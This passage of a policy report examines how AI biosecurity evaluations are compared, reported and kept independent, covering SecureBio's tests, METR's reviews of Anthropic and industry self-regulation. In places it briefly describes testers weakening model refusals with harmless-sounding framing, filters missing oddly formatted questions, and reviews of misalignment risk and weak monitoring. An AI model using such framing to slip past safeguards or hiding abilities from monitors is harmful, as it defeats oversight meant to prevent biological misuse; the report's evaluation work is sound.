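or 7 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is only 1.7 times as large. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap at least this big would still appear about 9% of the time. Scientists usually want that figure to be below 5% before they rule out chance.

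If each evaluator asked 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. But however many questions they asked, the whole gap could still come from one evaluator using high reasoning effort and the other low. One set of questions might also be harder. Both evaluators would learn more by asking the same questions with the same settings and comparing the answers one by one.

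Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the answer format hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on VCT, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format with a single correct choice for each question. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Reed and colleagues' own comparison has the same problem. To show why human baselines matter, they add expert scores to a chart of Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that the experts took VCT in a harder format than the model did. The chart is a good argument for reporting a baseline, but it cannot show by how much the model beat the experts on that test.

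Sometimes only part of a test is comparable. The developer of Beam left out the questions with images and used the other 107. It followed good practice by reporting that experts had scored 21.1% on those 107 and warning readers not to treat its result as a score on the full test.

Studies can also cause confusion by using the same word for different calculations. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it directly with 4.16 exaggerates the gap between the two studies.

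### Common terms and common reports

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by describing their work in the same way. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety tests, based on advice from its member companies and outside experts. It sorts tests by method into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies with people. It also sorts them by subject into scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate parts of the work.

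The taxonomy makes gaps easy to see. Only six of the 18 public sources the Forum listed included a controlled study with people. But two tests in the same category can still give results that should not be compared, as with the easy and hard formats of VCT, which are both benchmarks of the same knowledge.

Readers can spot such differences only if evaluators report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

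1. why the test is relevant to a threat, and what result would be worrying
2. how the authors wrote and marked it
3. which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards and how much elicitation
4. the scores, with their uncertainty
5. how people performed on the same test
6. what the developer concluded, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

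Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave them out of its public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body would then confirm in the report that it has seen them, so readers wouldn't have to take everything on trust.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them assessed the report separately. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

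Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty of its VCT scores but no human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse. Each company could therefore improve its reports a good deal just by copying its competitors. The three reports came out before STREAM existed, so these results are a starting point rather than a record of violations. They also come from companies that already disclosed more than most.

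STREAM covers the quality of reports rather than tests, so a developer could meet every criterion with a test that stopped distinguishing between models years ago. It is still probably the most useful attempt at common practice for biology, because it requires little of developers and lets outsiders find a test's faults for themselves.

### Governments run the same tests

Government institutes have gone further than common reporting and run tests together. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

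In the Network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and 96.4% in the American run. The teams shared their code and records and reviewed the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs picked out the final answer differently. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

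On a reading test, the British score was 73.3%, the Singaporean 77.5% and the American 82.7%. The gap this time came from differences in the instructions, not from a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining theirs and had told the model to reason step by step, while the others had used basic ones. The British result is a fair estimate of how the model does with little help, and the American one is closer to its best performance. Debugging can remove a gap like the one in mathematics, but for the reading test the teams first had to agree on what to measure.

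The Network addressed this in its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). It recommends that evaluators always mark answers the same way, but lets them vary the instructions and settings to suit the purpose of the test. If they want to find out what a model can do at its best, each model may need different instructions. This is the usual aim in biosecurity, because a determined attacker would also look for the instructions that work. When instructions differ, comparability depends on evaluators putting similar effort into each model.

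Elicitation also uses up questions. The Network advises evaluators to refine their instructions on one part of a test and report the score on another, typically 20% to 30% of the questions, so that they do not tune a model to the scored questions. For a test the size of VCT, that leaves between 56 and 84 questions for scoring. If two evaluators each used a different set of that size, their scores would have to differ by roughly 15 to 18 points to rule out chance. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and for small expert-written tests, evaluators would do better to refine their instructions on similar questions from elsewhere and save most of the test's own questions for the final score.

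The later exercises dealt with harder problems of method. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It took place in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and the full results appeared later in NAAIMES's *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

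Two findings from the third exercise also matter for biological tests. AI models that marked the agents' behaviour disagreed with human markers in about 23% to 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In the cyber tests, agents had run into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. A tester who looked only at the final score could therefore conclude that a model was safe when the test was faulty.

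In February 2026, the Network published a list of points its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty, and reports that non-specialists can understand. Few scientists would object to these, but five questions remained open, and two of them are central to biosecurity. Members had not agreed on whether evaluators should begin with an account of how a capability could lead to harm, or on how much evaluators should disclose about their methods.

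Members have since published their own answers. Canada's AI safety institute sets out its view in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of ISED, the country's innovation ministry. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. This is close to what the Frontier Model Forum and STREAM recommend, so the remaining disagreement is probably about particular cases.

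The Network has shown that governments can find out why their results differ, which few other bodies have done in public. Its help with biology is limited so far, because none of the three exercises took biology as its subject and the guidance leaves out uplift studies, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results. The Network is also an unlikely place for American and Chinese evaluators to compare methods. China is not a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US participation aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

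### A common danger threshold

Two companies can disagree about whether a model is dangerous even when the scores are identical. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving any company free to set stricter rules. They argue that without a common minimum, a company with a weak or vague threshold puts pressure on the others to lower theirs.

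The companies already word their lower thresholds similarly. Google DeepMind's concerns "low to medium resourced actors", who resemble the beginners in Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level. But OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could cross one threshold and not the other.

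Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as the common unit. For a given kind of attack, it is

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Some stages have alternative routes, and counting only one of them would underestimate the overall chance of success. If an attacker has two independent ways through a stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

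Anterola and colleagues could give rough numbers for cyberattacks, because there are many real attacks to count and agents can attack a practice network from start to finish. They could not do the same for biology, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against experience. No existing biological test covers the whole route to an attack, is accepted by the field and still leaves room for models to improve. The researchers therefore describe what a biological threshold should look like without setting one. A model would cross it if it raised an attacker's overall chance of success by a set factor, such as two, and did so by helping with the hardest practical stages. Beating experts on VCT would not be enough, since models already do that.

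A factor of two would be hard to measure. In Anthropic's own trials, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it, and plans written with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic gave no range of uncertainty, so the small rise may be due to chance. Even with 153 participants, the laboratory trial had a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. Determining reliably whether a model had reached such a threshold would probably require several times as many participants and more kinds of task.

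Anterola and colleagues were right not to set a numerical threshold, because one based on guesses would only look more rigorous than the present wording. They suggest that the FAR.AI-led group working for the European Commission could supply the missing estimates. Until then, companies could at least agree on a baseline to compare an AI-assisted novice with, such as a person with the tools of 2021 or a person with today's internet.

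### Evaluators from China and the West

NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, convene the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice, which addresses the comparability of biological test results. The group works through NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations that develop or run biological tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NTI, evaluators in these places have developed their methods in parallel, often with little technical contact, so their findings about the same model can appear to conflict.

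The group has strict rules:

- People take part by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership list.
- Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, a convention known as the Chatham House Rule.
- They may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and must keep the discussion of methods general.
- They may not share exact prompts, jailbreaks, weaknesses of particular models, laboratory instructions or unpublished test data, even in anonymous form.
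- The group does not test or certify models, audit companies' safety policies or decide whether a model is safe to release.

These rules remove most of the reasons an organisation might have for not taking part. A Chinese laboratory does not have to show its model to Americans, and an American company does not have to explain to Congress why it gave test data to a Chinese competitor. Export controls are also less of a concern because they generally do not cover public information.

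The group plans to produce a research agenda, a common template for reports, and a classification of tests that separates what evaluators test from what the result can establish. It also plans an exercise in which participants decide how they would respond to the same finding.

The most valuable exercise may be for all the participants to consider the same made-up model, such as one that scores 55% on a troubleshooting test where experts score 22%. Some would tighten its safeguards before release and others would not. They might disagree because some doubt that the test measures real troubleshooting, because they have different attackers in mind, or because they accept different levels of risk. More testing could settle only the first disagreement. Knowing why they disagree would keep evaluators from arguing about data when they differ about policy.

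Under its rules, the group can agree on what terms mean, which settings every report should state, when two published results cannot be compared, and what would count as good evidence that a model lacks a capability. None of this requires sharing secrets, and agreement between Chinese and Western evaluators on these points would be a real achievement. A regulator in one country could then read a report from another without first working out what its terms meant.

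The working group cannot explain why two private tests give different results, because its participants may exchange code and records of a model's answers only if these are already public. The American, British and Singaporean institutes did not find the cause of the difference in their mathematics results until they had exchanged such material. The group also cannot check whether a published report is accurate, or learn about a worrying result that a company has kept private.

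The group could avoid part of this problem by choosing a harmless test, such as troubleshooting a yeast culture, and an open-weight model. NTI allows the group to outline studies that organisations then carry out on their own. Each organisation would run the test and publish its code and full records, so the group could discuss every difference openly. This would show how far evaluators in the four jurisdictions differ when they test the same model, and the lessons would also apply to tests they can never share.

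Keeping the membership list unpublished is harder to justify than the other rules. It protects people who could face trouble at home for taking part, and it may be necessary for having any Chinese participants. But outsiders cannot tell whether the group includes the evaluators whose results matter most, or whether AI companies' employees outnumber independent scientists. NTI could reduce this problem without naming anyone by publishing how many participants come from each jurisdiction and how many work for AI developers, governments, universities and non-profits.

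## The independence of outside evaluators

Common methods make results easier to compare, but readers also need to know whether the evaluator was free to report what it found. An evaluator may refuse a company's money and still need its permission to publish, so calling it independent tells a reader little. Five questions separate the ways in which a developer can influence an evaluation:

1. **Who pays?** A company that pays can reward a lenient evaluator with more work.
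2. **Who chooses the tests?** A company that chooses can steer evaluators towards subjects on which its model looks safe.
3. **How much access does the evaluator get, and for how long?** Testers can miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses to show it or because they run out of time.
4. **Who may edit the report?** An editor can remove the evidence and leave a conclusion that nobody can check.
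5. **Who decides whether to publish it?** A company with a veto can let good reports out and keep bad ones private.

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. CAISI spends public money and chooses its own tests, but it gets access to an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The European Commission pays the FAR.AI-led group, so no developer controls that income, but the Commission keeps some of the resulting tests confidential. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design but had some influence over publication.

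### One week with GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The outer filters that block biological content were off, but the models could still refuse requests because of their training.

The newer version outscored every expert who had taken VCT, and every expert who had taken SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of work with human pathogens. It scored 53.2% on 96 questions that test knowledge only a handful of leading biologists have. The one expert who scored higher had answered only two questions.

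Refusals made the tests of agents harder to interpret. The newer version wholly or partly refused in 23% of attempts at disguising DNA orders from safety checks. It refused most tasks in ABLE, a test of whether an agent can use specialised biological models to redesign a protein, and the few remaining attempts did not support a firm conclusion. Some refusals also gave little protection, because the model declined, suggested a safer alternative, and then supplied part of the answer anyway. On ABLE's planning task it declined in every run, but many of its answers still met several of the marking criteria.

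Three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also questioned the models freely for about 22 hours. The models usually discussed dangerous subjects in general terms and withheld practical detail. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits the help a novice gets, but that an experienced attacker could still use the high-level advice. The specialists sometimes weakened a refusal by giving the request a harmless-sounding purpose.

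SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so it did not know whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. It does not blame the short window for this, and a team with a month might have made the same choice. But finding a good jailbreak usually takes repeated attempts and study of why each one failed, which is difficult to fit into a week that also includes four sets of questions, two agent tests and 22 hours of conversation.

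To solve the problem with ABLE, SecureBio needed a version of the model without safety training, because the model it had would have kept refusing even if there had been more time. Evaluators therefore need both enough time and the right kind of access. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, it had 18 days and several variants of the model, and it found a weakness that the outer filters had hidden.

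SecureBio used its own tests on GPT-5.5 and published its own report, which includes findings that OpenAI probably did not welcome. But it depended on OpenAI for the models and the dates. The online report does not state who paid for the work.

### A standard written by evaluators

SecureBio has since published rules that require it to disclose its funding. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI. The network is separate from the Frontier Model Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the network's launch invitation, lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, as well as a former acting director of CAISI. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies AI systems.

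SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard to its own work. Its rules answer all five questions, but each answer leaves something open:

| Question | SecureBio's rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | It may ask a company to cover costs, but never accepts payment that depends on the result | Whether a company that dislikes a report will hire SecureBio again |
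| Who chooses the tests? | SecureBio chooses the methods, and keeps some test questions from everyone outside | Which versions of the model the company supplies |
| How much access? | It asks for a version close to the public one and for one without filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate | Whether the company agrees |
| Who may edit? | The developer may point out confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable findings | Who settles a dispute over what is confidential |
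| Who publishes? | SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate | When disclosure is appropriate |

SecureBio itself removes information that could help an attacker. It decides what is too dangerous by checking the material against the types of request that models should refuse under its BioTIER benchmark, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It also withholds protected intellectual property. The report has to state whether any omission materially affects the conclusions.

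Suppose testers find that a filter misses dangerous questions written in an unusual format. The developer could ask SecureBio to leave out how the filter works, and SecureBio would probably leave out the format. The report would still have to state that the filter failed. This rule is good because it lets a developer protect a real secret without hiding a bad result.

Other rules protect the tests from the companies whose models are tested. SecureBio gives summary scores instead of results for each question, so developers cannot train a model to do well on particular questions. It also compares a model's scores on the questions it has shared and the ones it keeps private. A model that did much better on the shared questions would probably have seen them in training.

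SecureBio's account of AEF-1 mentions no penalty for an evaluator that breaks the standard. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, recommends that associations of AI assessors vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members when necessary. Without such a procedure, the public has to rely on each evaluator's concern for its reputation. The standard is still useful because an evaluator can cite it when a company asks for control over a report.

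### A critical review under a company's veto

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. It published the terms of its 2026 work for Anthropic in unusual detail, including what Anthropic could withhold, though that work did not concern biology.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low based on eight claims, including that models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The company gave METR the internal version of the report, which included material the public could not see.

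METR published its review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

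The reviewers had little formal independence. They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and the company could redact any part of their review or block it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing the company's comments, but kept all its conclusions.

Examples in the internal report led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic left those examples out of the public version, so outside readers learned that the private evidence was less favorable but had to trust METR about how much less.

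The review shows that a company with a veto may allow serious criticism, but not how often companies do so, because the public never sees the reviews they block.

METR worked under different terms for a second project. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

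Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

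Private access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally, and find a difference in emphasis that could not be seen from the public version alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in August the company publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Internally, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

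### The capture argument

Capture happens when a body that is supposed to watch an industry comes to serve it. Applied to AI evaluators, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluators need access to models and internal evidence.
2. Companies decide who gets that access.
3. An evaluator whose findings displease a company may lose it.
4. Evaluators will therefore soften their findings.

Outside evaluators need access if they want to test an unreleased model, see what it can do without its safeguards, or check a company's internal reasoning. SecureBio's trouble with ABLE and METR's discovery about the August report both support this.

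But evaluators can learn a lot from public products. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of how released models respond to hazardous and harmless requests. The share of hazardous requests that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% within about a month. In one week, the share of harmless and borderline requests that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, although it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. A system card published at launch could not have shown either change. Companies cannot easily take this source of findings away from evaluators, but such testing comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

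Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to use outside evaluators. In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use them "where appropriate". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 got no credit for involving internal auditors. The study assessed written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice than they promise.

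Developers are giving up some of this freedom. Anthropic has publicly committed to embedding outside evaluators, and companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company that has made such a promise would find it embarrassing to have no evaluator, but it can still choose which one.

METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on automated research and found the evidence inadequate. It objected that a staff survey had a small sample and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published reviews of both the original and the planned changes, as METR (2026) had done in March for a report on sabotage risks. Five months after the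 May review, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

This evidence is limited because METR's reviews in May, October and November gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model or delay a launch. METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator that concluded a product was too dangerous to sell would test the company's tolerance of criticism much more.

A company can also restrict access for good reasons, which makes retaliation difficult to prove. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that reduced an evaluator's access after such an incident might be protecting its secrets or punishing a critic. Outsiders could more easily tell which if developers had to give their reasons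 in writing and evaluators could publish them.

Evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access, but they also have reason to protect their credibility. A company gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes, so an evaluator known for leniency would have little to offer. This incentive protects the public only if outsiders can recognise leniency.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether an investigation was thorough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. By this standard, Anthropic's redactions in November did real damage, even though they left METR's conclusions intact.

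Social ties can influence evaluators even when no one threatens them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

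The strongest version of the charge, that METR cannot act as a meaningful check, now looks overstated, because METR published its sharpest criticisms after Gyges wrote. The objection about authority still stands, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make the company do anything.

The public could end up with softer reports even if every evaluator were honest, because companies could renew agreements with lenient evaluators more often than with strict ones. In a hypothetical field of five lenient and five strict evaluators, companies renew 90% of their agreements with the lenient ones and 60% with the strict ones each year, and no new evaluators enter. After three years, about 3.6 lenient evaluators and 1.1 strict ones would remain on average, raising the lenient share from half to 77% without anyone altering a report. These renewal rates are invented, but they show why it matters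 who chooses the evaluators, as well as whether their staff are honest.

The public evidence suggests that capture is a serious risk but not inevitable. The argument's best-supported claim is that companies control access, and its weakest is that critics get punished, although nobody has yet tested the latter with a finding that would force a company to give up a major product.

### Reducing the dependence

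Evaluators could draw their money from several companies. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund, in which the Frontier Model Forum would gather the first money from its founding members. If five companies paid equal shares, an evaluator that offended one of them would lose at most a fifth of this income. But all five might prefer lenient evaluators. Developers could supply the money, but people with no stake in those companies should decide who receives it.

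Studying several companies helps in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If one had pulled out, METR could have continued with the other three, and readers would have noticed who was missing. But an evaluator shut out by OpenAI still could not test OpenAI's next model, even if it had access to other companies' models.

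Publishing the terms of an evaluation takes little effort and makes pressure on the evaluator easier to see. METR opens its reviews with a statement of what the company could redact and whether it did. Every evaluator could also disclose who paid, which versions it received and when, and whether the company had a veto. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the result, although disclosure does not prevent a bad arrangement.

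A legal right to access would make outside evaluators more independent, because a company could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. The comparison leaves out that bank supervisors are powerful mainly because the bank cannot remove them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for companies to provide appropriate access but does not define it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators need. Clear qualification requirements would stop companies from choosing an obviously unsuitable evaluator, though companies might still choose the most lenient of the qualified ones.

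Government contracts give evaluators income that developers do not control. SecureBio, for example, has contracts with CAISI and the European Commission. But the evaluator then depends on its government client, and government-sponsored work can stall, as the NIST consortium did. An evaluator funded by government contracts, charitable grants and limited company payments is safer than one that relies on any single source.

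### Working alongside developers

Joining a consortium with developers can both strengthen and weaken an evaluator. Developers know how to get good performance from their models, and an evaluator that never talks to them may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, points out that many older evaluations treated models as chatbots, while current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. An evaluator that regularly meets several developers also relies less on the goodwill of any one of them.

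The drawback of consortia is that they give companies a say in how others judge them. OpenAI offers its recommendations partly to inform emerging standards for outside evaluation. A developer has an interest in standards that are cheap to meet and leave it plenty of control, though much of OpenAI's advice may be technically sound. Members who work together for years may also come to share assumptions about which risks are serious, and evaluators may hesitate to criticise people they will see at the next meeting. Membership can also bring formal restrictions, such as NIST's limits on what members say in public.

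An alliance of evaluators has a different advantage, which is that its members can refuse a developer's terms together. Suppose a developer offers to let one of three evaluators test a new model, on the condition that the developer can veto the report. An evaluator that refuses alone loses the work to a competitor. If all three have adopted a standard that rules out vetoes, the developer must drop the condition or launch the model without an outside test.

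This works only if the developer wants the test and cannot find a fourth evaluator willing to accept the veto. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More evaluators would mean more testing but would also give developers more choice, so newcomers need to adopt the same minimum terms.

Evaluators should therefore negotiate among themselves their conditions for access, editing and publication, and work with developers on the technical side of testing models well. SecureBio already does something close to this. It wrote AEF-1 with other evaluators and worked with developers on the laboratory trial.

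## Why companies cooperate without being forced to, and when they stop

Evaluators can jointly refuse a developer's terms only if none of them accepts those terms to win the work. Developers have the same problem when they cooperate. If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, the public would probably blame the whole industry, so every company gains when one of them makes such misuse less likely. But each would prefer a competitor to pay for it, which economists call free riding.

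Suppose five firms can each spend $3 million on safety work that gives every firm, including the one that pays, a benefit worth $1 million. Each contribution produces $5 million in benefits for the group, but the firm that pays gets back only $1 million. It loses $2 million, so none of the firms pays. If all five paid, each would receive $5 million in benefits and come out $2 million ahead.

Suppose the firms that contribute also exchange private information, such as warnings about new jailbreaks, and that this is worth 2.5 to each of them. Contributing then returns 3.5, which is more than it costs, so the firms join.

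| Net gain to one firm | The other four pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| It does not pay | 4 | 0 |
| It pays, with no private information on offer | 2 | −2 |
| It pays and exchanges private information | 4.5 | −2 |

A lone contributor still loses 2, because it has nobody to exchange information with. Such a club is therefore hard to start unless several firms join at once, as the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum did. It is also fragile. In a club of five where each member's reports are worth 0.625 to every other member, each firm gets 2.5 from the other four. If one firm leaves, the remaining four each get only 1.875 from the others, so contributing returns a total of 2.875 and they would do better to leave too.

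Firms also differ in how much they have to lose. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* uses the economist Mancur Olson's work to explain why a large company may pay even when others free ride. Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that improving it was worth the cost. In the example, a firm that gained 4 from its own safety work would pay for it whatever the others did. This may be partly why the largest AI companies founded the Forum.

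### Why a warning is easier to share than a delay

Threat information suits reciprocal exchange. A company that finds a jailbreak has already done the work, so sharing it takes little extra effort, and the company gets its competitors' discoveries in return. The exchange also continues for years, so a company that takes warnings without giving any may not receive the next one if the others notice.

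Delaying a profitable release is much harder. Suppose waiting three months costs a company 30 in lost sales, and the safety work it does in that time is worth 8 to each of the five firms. The delay is worthwhile for the group because the total benefit of 40 exceeds the 30 in lost sales. But the company that waits has a net loss of 22, and no ordinary exchange of information would make up for that. Its competitors each gain 8 without waiting, and probably win some of its customers as well. Competition law also makes it risky for the firms to agree to wait together.

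AI companies' behavior so far fits the theory. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks under their agreement, while most of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues examined were vague about pausing development. The wording could be vague for other reasons, since a company may sincerely expect never to need a pause. Older industries provide better evidence because their schemes ran long enough for researchers to see what the members did.

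### The chemical industry polices itself

The US chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed during the 1980s, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company that improved alone could do little to improve its own reputation. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

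The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required practices but set no level of performance. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

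Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied the programme.

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

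They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business, so that they didn't mistake a large factory for a badly run one.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members sped up their cuts after 1990 while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

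The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. None of King and Lenox's tests showed members improving faster than non-members. In their fixed-effects test, which compares each firm with its own record at other times, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

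*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems other than free riding that could explain this. One is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from being listed beside careful ones. The other is moral hazard, in which a member can adopt the outward form of a code and skip the work because nobody checks.

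A club of AI developers could suffer from both problems. The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements guard somewhat against adverse selection, but the Forum offers the public much less protection against moral hazard. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because the law made factories report their emissions. Nobody could do a similar study of the Forum, which does not even publish the number of warnings its members share.

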